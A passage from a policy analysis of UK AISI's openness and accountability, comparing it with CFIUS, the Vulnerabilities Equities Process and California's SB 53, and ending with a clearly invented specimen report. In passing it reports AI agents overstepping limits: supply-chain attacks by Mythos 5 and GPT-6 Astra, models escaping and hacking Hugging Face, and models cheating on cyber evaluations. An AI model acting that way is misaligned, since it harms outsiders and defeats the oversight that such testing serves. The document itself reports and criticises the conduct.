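The British government set up UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is a research team inside a government department and has no founding law. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had still not introduced a bill by October 2026, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026).

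The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* cites press reports of an earlier plan for a bill that would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turned UK AISI into an arm's-length body, a public body with some independence from ministers. Such bodies usually publish their own annual reports and accounts, so the change might also have given Parliament a yearly report on UK AISI.

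It has also become harder to tell who is in charge of UK AISI. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged the institute's parent department, which covered science, with the business department, as Civil Service World reported in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, works in both the merged department and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

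UK AISI has more than three times the Center's staff, according to Transformer. Press comparisons with the Center's budget imply that UK AISI gets $80–90 million a year. The UK government's latest budget added £500 million for a group of programs that includes advanced AI testing, cyber defenses, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, does not give UK AISI's share of that money.

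Developers choose whether to let UK AISI test their models before release. In 2024 a House of Commons committee found that some had not, despite an agreement at an international summit in November 2023. It asked the next government to name any developer that had refused (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). Access seems to have improved since. Narayan's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), put the number of models tested at over 30. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

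But UK AISI does not always publish on the models it can access. Its list includes an evaluation of Mythos Preview but none devoted to Fable, the model the US government forced offline that month.

### Progress reports, papers and tools

UK AISI and the task force that preceded it at first published progress reports every few months. The third, in February 2024, announced 23 new researchers and the start of testing AI models before release. The fourth, in May, reported a technical team of more than 30, a new office in San Francisco and a partnership with Canada. These reports mostly covered UK AISI's growth. It published its first test results in a separate technical post on the same day as the fourth report.

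The fourth was the last in the series. UK AISI published a review of its first year in November 2024. Its director wrote another at the end of 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*, and described it as a reflection on "the year's biggest achievements" (Beaumont, 2025). A director who is selecting achievements has little reason to include failures, so these reviews are weak evidence of how well UK AISI does its job.

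The research papers are more useful to outsiders because they describe experiments that other scientists can criticize. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published UK AISI's large study of how AI models persuade people. In October 2025 UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published a study suggesting that attackers could corrupt a model's training data more easily than people had thought.

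UK AISI also gives away much of its testing software. Inspect, which it released in April 2024, runs tests on language models and records the results. Later releases include a set of tasks that measure whether an AI agent can break out of a "sandbox", the sealed-off environment in which testers run it. With these tools, a university can apply UK AISI's methods to any model it can access, though it can't repeat tests whose questions UK AISI keeps private.

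In some posts, UK AISI describes weaknesses in its tests. In July 2026 it disclosed that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Another post explained that the usual limits on computing power affect the results, so a low score may understate what a model can do.

#### An accident in UK AISI's own tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in one of UK AISI's routine cyber tests took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". UK AISI reported the incident publicly. In October it published a follow-up post on why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on).

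Narayan's written statement to Parliament on September 7 covered this incident alongside others at OpenAI and Anthropic. UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Narayan wrote that existing best practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents", which implies that UK AISI had fallen short on at least one of these. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated, and began to restrict internet access and monitor tests as they ran.

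This is the best evidence that UK AISI will publish something embarrassing about itself. The institute named the model, admitted that the harm reached outsiders and described the repairs. However, it investigated its own failure, and Narayan mentioned no outside investigator.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

For its first two years, UK AISI shared its results mainly "within government channels and with AI companies", according to its own *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published an overview for the public. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the overview as a way to cut through "hype and misinformation".

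The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 advanced systems. It covers hacking, chemistry and biology, the ability to work without supervision, loss of human control, safeguards, and effects on society. Most of the results are totals or trends from the institute's own tests.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at an apprentice's level | Just over 10% solved in early 2024 | 50% in 2025 |
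| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% solved in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Simplified versions of steps a model would need to copy itself across the internet | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% for two models by summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to jailbreak a model for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours for a model released six months later |

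Some of the percentages are easy to misread. UK AISI found that models beat experts on open-ended biology questions by up to 60%. The experts, most of whom had doctorates, scored 38%, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%. A reader who instead added 60 percentage points to the experts' score would think the model scored 98%.

UK AISI also estimated how fast models' hacking skills were growing. It measured the length of a task by how long it takes a human. The length of task that a model could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every eight months, which is growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

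That estimate was soon out of date. According to Narayan's statement, UK AISI reported in May 2026 that the doubling time since late 2024 had been five months, which works out to growth by a factor of about 5.3 a year, and that the newest models were ahead of even that trend. If UK AISI had published only a yearly report, readers would have had the slower figure for seven more months.

By late October 2026 UK AISI had not listed a second edition, though one might follow in December, a year after the first. It had updated parts of the first edition in separate posts. In July, for example, it estimated that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

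#### What readers lose without the names

UK AISI writes that it wants to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Many of its charts plot the best score so far, whichever model achieved it. When it compares jailbreaking times, it describes the models only as two leading systems and calls one of them "Model B".

Readers lose little when a report leaves out model names if every model has the same problem. UK AISI found "universal" jailbreaks, attacks that work on many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. Customers of any company whose model it had tested could conclude that the model had such a weakness, and no company could complain of being singled out.

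Leaving out model names does much more damage when the models differ. Simple jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems, while others withstood attacks by specialists for many hours. UK AISI attributes most of this difference to how much effort companies put into their defenses and which products they chose to protect. This is a serious criticism, but a hospital choosing between two AI products can't tell which one it applies to. The company with the weak product also avoids the embarrassment that might have led it to spend more on safeguards.

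Outsiders also can't check the figure of seven hours, because they would need to know which model UK AISI attacked, and preferably which version. Brand and Lambert had that information when they challenged the Center's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Evaluations that name the model

UK AISI does name models elsewhere. After its joint reports with the US institute in 2024, its list of posts shows none devoted to evaluating a named company's models for about eleven months. In November 2025 it published tests of three Claude models for misalignment, roughly a tendency to act against what people intend. One of the models was a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5.

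In spring 2026 UK AISI evaluated the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It ranked GPT-5.5 among the strongest models it had tested and reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. UK AISI's joint assessment with the Center of Kimi K3 followed in July. On September 28 UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

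These posts weaken the case for a general American ban on official reports about American models. Even if publishing a named score for GPT-5.5's hacking skills were dangerous, an American ban would not have stopped the UK institute from publishing one.

The report on GPT-6 Astra is also relevant to the fear that companies will stop cooperating if a government publishes bad news about them. OpenAI was evidently still talking to the British authorities two weeks later, when its representatives appeared before a House of Commons committee that asked AI companies how they work with UK AISI. But two weeks is a short time, and a company might react by quietly sharing less. Developers also benefit from cooperating, because UK AISI's staff find flaws for them to fix. According to Transformer, the staff routinely find flaws that other government agencies miss.

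Whether UK AISI names the system it tested seems to depend on the subject of the evaluation as well as on consent. The named evaluations on the list since November 2025 are about hacking and misbehavior. None is about whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, and the results UK AISI has published on that subject are mostly anonymous.

### Ministers, accounts and auditors

Ministers are responsible to Parliament for UK AISI and have a lot of influence over what the public learns from it. On November 29, 2026, its directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that AI might outpace people's ability to control it. At his request, they published the letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits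 Times, 2026) quotes the directors' view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the same afternoon to support his plan for an international agreement on AI. The warning may well be right, and the directors admitted they were highly uncertain. But the letter helped the prime minister make his case. If UK AISI had written that his policy was failing, he could have kept the letter private.

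UK AISI's staff have other links to the government. While Jade Leung was its chief technology officer, she was also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026 she became vice-chair of UK AISI and security adviser to a government AI task force, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In Transformer's view, UK AISI has more influence across government than the Center does, and such links are probably part of the reason. Similar links worried critics when the Center's staff began reporting to the White House, though the British arrangement is at least public.

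UK AISI's department reports the institute's spending in its annual report and accounts, and the department's top official answers to Parliament for the money. UK AISI is a very small part of a department that funds much of the country's scientific research, so the accounts are unlikely to contain much about its tests. The merger will also make it harder to compare one year's accounts with the next.

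The National Audit Office (NAO) audits those accounts for Parliament. It may also investigate whether a public body gives good value for money, but by law it can't question the merits of government policy. It could therefore examine whether UK AISI's findings reach officials in time, or whether developers act on them, but not whether Britain should have made testing compulsory. There seems to be no NAO study of UK AISI so far, so Parliament has no auditor's opinion on whether the tests are worth the money.

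Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers UK AISI as part of its department, so members of the public can request its records. Before withholding material to protect a company's commercial interests, officials must usually weigh the harm to the company against the public interest in releasing it. The American exemption for company secrets has no such balancing test. But the British law completely exempts information from or about the intelligence agencies. UK AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, so a request for the results of its hacking tests might be refused.

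### What the committees asked

Parliamentary committees have pressed UK AISI and its ministers harder than anyone else has, especially after the accidents of summer 2026. On September 4 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the escape of OpenAI's models. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what rules require companies to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She gave him two weeks to reply and said she intended to publish his answer.

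UK AISI publishes dozens of posts a year but can still be slow to answer questions it didn't choose. The Business and Trade Committee had asked to meet it in July for an inquiry into AI and jobs. According to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, UK AISI took almost two months to respond and then offered a date when members would be away. Byrne told its director that "this is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

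The letter may have helped. UK AISI gave evidence to Byrne's committee on October 13, on the same day as former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four AI companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes that session as the start of a long-term inquiry, so UK AISI should expect more invitations. (The committee had taken a longer name after the merger.)

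The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on November 18. *Guardrails for growth* calls UK AISI's work "invaluable" but warns that it depends on voluntary cooperation. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that UK AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose accidents, or that anyone will act when UK AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The report identifies ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of a legal power to access models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and a duty to report incidents.

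The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a separate committee of both houses, had called in September for a new AI law and an oversight body with real powers (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee wanted that body to regulate the whole AI supply chain, a much larger job than UK AISI's.

The Business Committee's list of ten gaps does not include the lack of a duty on UK AISI to publish its own results. The members may have seen no need for such a duty because UK AISI already publishes so much. But a British minister could tell UK AISI to stop publishing, as American officials reportedly told the Center, without breaking any law on UK AISI's reporting.

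A legal right to test models would also have limited reach. The Business Committee notes that American and Chinese companies, largely outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could perhaps make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then delay its British release.

### UK AISI's reasons for withholding detail

UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tests "to prevent misuse". A good set of questions about making a virus shows which steps are difficult, so publishing it could help someone trying to make one, even without the answers. This justifies keeping the questions private, but it does not explain why the *Frontier AI Trends Report* leaves out the names of the models tested.

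The report's stated aim of avoiding comparisons between developers is fairly sensible. A report on two years of progress does not need to help buyers choose a model. Models also change so quickly that a ranking of systems from 2024 would have been of little use to a buyer in December 2025.

Another reason for anonymity is probably that companies prefer it and can refuse access. With names removed, UK AISI could combine results from more than 30 systems without negotiating over each one, and could say bluntly that it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested. A named report might have covered fewer companies or used softer language. This is a good argument for an anonymous report if the body also publishes named evaluations, but a much weaker one if it publishes nothing else.

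Even then, UK AISI could disclose which companies cooperate. In 2024, the committee asked ministers to name any developer that refuses early access. Doing so would not reveal test questions or company secrets, and it would give companies a reason to agree to testing, because refusals would be public.

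## Public totals from confidential reviews of investments and software flaws

UK AISI decided for itself which totals to publish and whose names to leave out. S. 3952 would let NIST's director choose the totals. Congress made that choice for two US federal schemes that also publish anonymous totals about confidential work. One scheme reviews foreign investments and must publish a dozen figures a year. The other decides what to do about software flaws that the government discovers, and must publish two. California has a similar law for AI accidents, with the first totals due on January 1, 2027.

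### How the foreign investment committee reports

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) checks whether foreign investors' deals threaten national security. The Treasury Department chairs it, and its other members include the Departments of Defense, Justice and Commerce. Filing is voluntary except for certain deals. Companies can file a short "declaration", which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full "notice", which it can review for up to 45 days and usually investigate for up to 45 more. CFIUS can clear the deal, demand safeguards in a "mitigation agreement" or refer the deal to the president, who may block it and must announce the decision.

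Almost everything else stays secret. CFIUS will not confirm that a company has filed, and the filings are exempt from FOIA. On its website, CFIUS argues that strict confidentiality encourages companies to come forward early. Supporters of the consent rule in H.R. 9363 could make the same argument about AI developers. But CFIUS has other ways to get companies to cooperate. It can review a deal that nobody filed, and a company whose deal is cleared gets a "safe harbor", a near-guarantee that the government won't reopen the matter. The Center has neither, so it depends more on developers' trust.

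The statute, reproduced on GovInfo, requires a report to the leaders of the responsible committees in both houses before July 31 each year. The full report must list every notice, with the outcome, the parties, their line of business and any withdrawal. If CFIUS has recommended that the president block a deal, the classified version must include that recommendation, and members of Congress can request a briefing. Under another subsection, in the 2018 edition of the U.S. Code, proprietary information that identifies a company may go only to a committee that promises to keep it confidential, unless the company consents.

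Since 2018, the statute has required the public version to include twelve items, among them the number of filings, investigations, withdrawals and refilings, and how long CFIUS takes at each stage. The public version does not have to list deals. If CFIUS takes more than ten business days on average to respond to notices, it must explain why. The 2018 law also required the chair to testify every year about money and staff, but that requirement expired in August 2025.

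### What the 2025 totals reveal

The public report for 2025 was out by September 4, 2026, when the law firm Wiley summarized it in *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). These are the main figures in CFIUS's report:

| Measure | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Notices | 207 |
| Declarations | 140 |
| Investigations | 114 |
| Notices that companies withdrew | 61 |
| Notices with safeguards or conditions | 25 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 |
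| Agreements and conditions that CFIUS was monitoring at the end of the year | 234 |
| Visits to check compliance | 40 |

The 207 notices probably cover about 170 deals, because companies that withdraw a notice often file a new one. They refiled 51 of the 61 withdrawn notices, 37 of them within the year. Most companies withdrew after CFIUS told them that their deal posed a risk, to gain time to consider CFIUS's terms. Refiling is therefore a rough sign of a difficult case.

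Chinese investors filed the most notices, 33, but CFIUS adds that Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada led when each deal is counted only once. Canadian investors filed only 15 notices. If that ranking covers notices alone, the 33 Chinese notices involved at most 15 deals, an average of at least two notices per deal. Chinese deals evidently had more difficulty in review than most, which readers can infer from the totals without knowing which companies were involved.

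CFIUS reports an average of 83 days for cases that went to investigation. It discloses that this figure leaves out the days when lapses in government funding stopped the clock, which came to more than 120 in total. A company whose case was open during a lapse could have waited much longer than the average suggests.

CFIUS also looks for deals that companies perhaps should have filed but didn't. In 2025 it identified "thousands" of candidates, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing for nine. These counts are useful because they show how many cases reached each stage, but "thousands" is too vague. The 90 investigations would be 4.5% of 2,000 candidates but only 1% of 9,000. The statute requires CFIUS to report the number of candidates, although perhaps only in the full report to Congress.

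The biggest gap concerns broken promises. CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions and made 40 site visits, so it visited at most 17% of them that year. It writes that "many instances of noncompliance" bring no penalty, but gives no count. Two companies might have broken their agreements, or a hundred. (It did issue two formal findings of noncompliance in 2025, but those were about failures to file.)

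So an outsider could detect only some failures. If CFIUS became slow, the averages would show it, and companies waiting for approval would complain. But if CFIUS wrongly cleared a sale and a foreign government then stole the American firm's chip designs, the deal would still appear in the totals as a success. Congress could at least find that deal in its own list.

CFIUS is more open about one omission from the public version. The statute requires an evaluation of whether any country or company has a coordinated strategy to buy American firms with critical technologies. CFIUS reviewed 166 cases involving such firms in 2025, but writes that it cannot give a meaningful unclassified summary of the intelligence agencies' assessment. Readers at least know that the assessment exists and that Congress can ask for it.

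### Software flaws and the decision to tell vendors

Federal agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide together whether to tell a product's maker about a software flaw or keep it secret. Suppose analysts at the National Security Agency find a flaw in a popular router that its maker doesn't know about. If they tell the maker, it can fix the flaw and protect its customers. The agency can instead keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on foreign targets, but a criminal or another government may find it too.

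Its charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favors disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* reported that the White House also promised yearly statistics on how many flaws the government kept and how many it disclosed. Critics of the process had demanded both numbers.

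Congress began requiring a yearly report in December 2019, but it required less public information than the White House had promised. Under the U.S. Code, the director of national intelligence must send the two intelligence committees a classified report on how many flaws agencies submitted for review, how many the government disclosed, and how many flaws in each category were excluded from review. An unclassified appendix must give only the number disclosed and the number of those "known to have been patched". Neither the report nor the appendix has to state how many flaws the government kept secret.

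Congress didn't require anyone to publish even the appendix until March 2022. The first figures became public around January 2025, about fifteen months after the fiscal year they covered ended and more than seven years after the White House's promise. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, published them, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, and they got little notice. There seems to be no public appendix for a later year, although one could have gone unnoticed too.

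The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), is three short paragraphs long. The government disclosed 39 software flaws in fiscal 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were cases from earlier years that agencies had reconsidered. The appendix lists the number known to have been patched as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

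That answer is hard to defend. The government tells vendors about flaws so that they will fix them, and the law had required this number since 2019. The government knows which 39 flaws it disclosed, and vendors often announce their fixes, so checking which flaws were fixed would take little work, even if a few vendors had fixed their products quietly.

### The missing denominator

A total without a denominator gives the number of successes or failures but not the number of cases in which they could have happened. Thirty-nine disclosures could mean that the government discloses nearly every software flaw it finds or that it keeps almost all of them secret.

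The share of a year's new flaws that the government discloses is

share = d / (s + x)

where d is the number of new flaws it disclosed, s the number that agencies submitted for review, and x the number they excluded. For fiscal 2023 the public knows only that d was 29. (The other ten disclosures belong to earlier years, so including them would inflate the share.) If agencies submitted 40 flaws and excluded none, the government disclosed about 73%. If they submitted 40 and excluded 250, it disclosed 10%. The public appendix would be identical in both cases.

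The exclusions are the easiest way to make the process look generous. Zero Day notes that loopholes let agencies keep some flaws out of review. An agency that sent only its least useful flaws for review could disclose all of them and report a 100% disclosure rate. In 2015 the National Security Agency announced that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how many there were.

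Only the ten older cases reveal anything about the flaws the government keeps secret. If agencies reconsidered these cases, they had presumably decided against disclosure the first time, so people kept using products with these ten flaws while the government knew about them.

The total number of flaws in reserve does not identify any product, and the White House evidently thought in 2017 that it could publish the number safely. One reason to keep it secret is that it gives a foreign government some idea of American hacking power, and a sudden jump might reveal a new source. Rounding the number or combining several years would reveal even less.

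A percentage would be a large improvement on the count of 39 alone, but it would give every flaw equal weight. One flaw in the software that runs hospitals matters more to the public than ten minor flaws in an obsolete printer. The Center's figure of more than 40 evaluations also lacks a denominator, because the public doesn't know how many models developers released without offering them for testing.

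### California's yearly incident summaries

The nearest AI example is California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Under the state's Business and Professions Code, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents. Developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

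From 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that readers will not learn which models pose the threat. The law does not specify which figures to include, so the office may group incidents by type or severity, or provide little breakdown.

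The total will depend heavily on which incidents qualify. SB 53 counts the theft of a model or a loss of control over one only if it injures or kills someone. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models, which hacked Hugging Face, fell below the threshold. The first yearly report could therefore omit one of the best-known AI accidents of 2026, and readers who saw a total of zero might think little had gone wrong that year.

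A lawsuit suggests how much the total could miss. On November 16 California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state alleges company officials admitted losing control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents". These are one side's claims, and many of the 80 events may have been trivial. The count is also hard to interpret without the number of tests, because 80 failures in a thousand tests would be far more alarming than 80 in ten million. If the attorney general could not get the full record with subpoenas, a researcher could not reconstruct it from an anonymous summary.

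Two other provisions make the total hard to interpret. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The yearly summary covers only reviewed reports, so its total may be lower than the number received. The office may also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead, even one that doesn't require them to report to California. If Congress passed such a rule and developers switched to it, California's total could fall even if no AI system had become safer.

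The definition may still change. In August, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the state to strengthen SB 53. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These developments probably come too late to affect the report due in January.

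In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They see the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law can't do that well if the most informative accidents are never counted.

### Comparing the three

| Question | CFIUS | VEP | California |
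|---|---|---|---|
| What does the public total count? | Filings, investigations and their results | Flaws the government disclosed | Incidents the state office has reviewed |
| Who chooses the categories? | Congress, in detail | Congress, but only two | The legislature defines an incident, and the office chooses the rest |
| Which number is missing? | Broken agreements | Flaws submitted, excluded or kept | Reports not yet reviewed, and accidents below the threshold |
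| Which failure could an outsider detect? | Slow reviews | Failure to track patches | A late report |
| Which failure would stay hidden? | Clearing a dangerous deal | Keeping a dangerous flaw | A developer's failure to report |

CFIUS gives outsiders the most information, mainly because Congress requires it to report the same long list of figures every year. For example, companies withdrew 28% of notices after an investigation began in 2025, up from 23% in 2024. But nearly all of these figures concern workload and speed. Congress required them in the same law that set deadlines for answering companies, and nobody seems to have argued as hard for a public count of broken agreements.

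A precise legal demand for a number isn't enough if the agency has never collected the data. When Congress asked about patches under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), the answer was "unknown". The agency would first have needed a duty to collect that number.

California's law gives officials the most discretion. The office could choose better categories than a legislature would have, and change them as AI changes. It could also change them in a bad year, making that year impossible to compare with the one before. Late reports are easy to spot because the state's public register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists each year's due date until at least 2038, with space for the filing date and a link.

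Lawmakers' access differs just as much. Congress gets a list of CFIUS's cases, and its intelligence committees get the figures on software flaws submitted and excluded but cannot publish them. California's legislature is entitled only to the anonymous summary, though the emergency office or the attorney general may choose to send it the full incident reports.

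## What the cases share and what a yearly report could contain

Six existing schemes show how a testing or reviewing body can report on sensitive work, and two of the bills before Congress would require reports about the Center. They differ most in who controls the information and in what happens when a report is late or missing.

| Scheme | Who receives the report | What it must count | Who decides on withholding | Can the tested party block release? | Deadline | If no report comes |
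|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon weapons tests | Defense leaders and Congress, at the same time | Each program's tests, and any waived or changed | The testing director | No, but the military departments can add comments | January 31 | No set penalty, but a missing report on one weapon delays full production |
| NIST face recognition tests | The public | Error rates of each named algorithm | NIST, under the participation agreement | Not once NIST has the software | None, as NIST updates results continually | No set penalty |
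| UK AISI | Whomever it chooses | Nothing | UK AISI and ministers | Not formally, but it can refuse access | None | Nothing |
| CFIUS | Committee leaders, with a shorter public version | Every notice for Congress, twelve items for the public | Congress in the statute, then CFIUS | It can keep its name from the public but not its deal out of the totals | July 31 | No set penalty |
| Software flaws (VEP) | The intelligence committees, with a public appendix | Flaws submitted, excluded and disclosed for Congress, only those disclosed and patched for the public | The director of national intelligence | No, and the vendor may not know of the flaw | Once a year | No set penalty |
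| California AI incidents | The legislature and the public | Incidents the state office has reviewed | The emergency office | No | January 1, from 2027 | A visible gap in a public register |
| H.R. 9363 (bill) | Two congressional committees | Budget and staffing, but no tests | The secretary of commerce | Yes for what it shares, unclear for test results | 90 days after the president's budget | No set penalty |
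| S. 3952 (bill) | The same two committees | Nothing, though it must summarize partners' contributions | The company that supplied the material | Yes for what it labels confidential, but not anonymous totals | A year after enactment, then yearly | No set penalty |

None of the six existing schemes has a formal rule that lets the tested party suppress a finding once it exists, although UK AISI may in practice ask a developer's consent before naming it. Both bills would give AI developers more control than these schemes do. The usual justification is that developers take part voluntarily, and The Next Web points out that they can withdraw from their agreements with the Center at any time. Face recognition companies and UK AISI's partners also take part voluntarily, but with less control than the bills would give AI developers.

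The government could also reduce the risk of withdrawal by preparing a compulsory alternative. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, predicts that voluntary sharing will become inadequate as developers have more to lose from transparency. It recommends that the White House science office, the federal AI evaluation center and other agencies plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case that happens. A developer would have less to gain from withdrawing if it expected the government to respond by making participation compulsory.

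Only the Pentagon's testers write reports that a weapons program needs before it can proceed, so the people who want a weapon also want the report on it. Nobody needs the Center's reports in this way. Congress could create a similar incentive by withholding part of the commerce secretary's travel budget until the report arrives, as it has sometimes done with other departments. Withholding the Center's own money would punish its staff for a delay that their superiors might have caused.

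Two of the cases show that a stronger law doesn't always bring more openness. UK AISI publishes a great deal although it has no duty to publish. The Pentagon's testers work under the most detailed law in the table, yet they removed 25 years of reports from public view. A legal duty seems to protect Congress's access to reports better than the public's. If lawmakers want to protect both, the law should require a public version and specify where the Center must post it and for how long.

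### Four levels of disclosure

In August 2026 Axios reported that the White House would not release its updated framework for the voluntary testing of advanced models. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the public would not learn the criteria, the companies covered or even which companies the government had invited. He accepts that officials must withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but he wants those restrictions to be narrow and sees no reason to hide definitions and criteria.

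Sorting the contents of a yearly report into four levels would be one way to do this.

| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| Public by default | Methods, counts of evaluations, agreement terms, named results for released models |
| Public after a delay or a fix | Named results for unreleased models, descriptions of repaired flaws |
| Aggregate only | Numbers of open flaws |
| Classified annex | The most dangerous open flaws, results of classified tests, the secret threshold for covered models |

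Methods belong in the first level because readers can't interpret a score without them. The Center should disclose how many attempts a model got, what tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on. It can do this without printing the questions from a private test, which should be left out of every report, even a secret one. Counts of evaluations are also safe to publish, and NIST evidently thought so too, since it announced "more than 40" evaluations.

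The Center should publish its standard agreement and any departures from it. Readers need to know how many days the testers get, whether the developer sees the results first and whether it can object to publication. If only the standard agreement were public, a powerful company could negotiate terms that disclose less without the public knowing. The Center can still withhold the practical details of how it protects a company's model.

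The Center should wait until a model is released before publishing its result by name. Before release, there are no customers to warn, and publishing the score could help the developer's competitors. If the developer cancels the model, the Center could keep the result in its totals and never publish it by name.

Unfixed flaws are the hardest to fit into a yearly report. If the Center waits for a fix before it publishes anything, a slow developer can keep a flaw from the public. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the vendor 90 days, then publish whether or not it has acted. The Center could set a similar limit but publish only the flaw's existence and severity, not how to exploit it. Nobody can repair the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so for those models the Center could issue that warning immediately. H.R. 9333, another bill before the House Science Committee,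 would have NIST's director consider policies and norms for disclosing AI flaws that people report.

The annex should be short. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicts that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Each copy of a working attack adds to that risk. The annex can leave out the attack itself, because members of Congress only need to know which model has the flaw, what an attacker could do with it, which agencies the Center has warned and when the developer expects to fix it.

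Officials can't classify commercially sensitive flaws that have no bearing on national security. Congress could handle those flaws by copying the CFIUS rule on sharing company names with committees in confidence.

### A specimen report

The sample report below covers fiscal year 2031. Every company and number in it is invented. An "evaluation" is a test of one version of a model under one written plan, and a flaw is "serious" if it lets an outsider take control of an AI agent or defeats a safeguard against weapons or cyberattacks. The flaw counts cover only the six developers with agreements.

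| Entry | Fiscal 2031 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Agreements in force | 6: Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, Elm and Fir |
| Departures from the standard terms | 1: Fir allows 10 days of testing instead of 30 |
| Major models these developers released | 20: 14 tested before release, 3 tested afterwards, 3 never offered |
| Evaluations already running on the first day | 6 |
| Evaluations started | 48 |
| Evaluations finished | 45: 30 with a developer's access, 15 on downloaded models |
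| Evaluations stopped early | 3: 2 because a developer withdrew its model, 1 for lack of staff |
| Evaluations still running on the last day | 6 |
| Finished and published | 27: 13 with access, 14 on downloaded models |
| Finished, awaiting a release or a fix | 10, all with access |
| Finished and withheld | 8: 5 classified, 2 for company information, 1 to protect a private test |
| Serious flaws already open on the first day | 9 |
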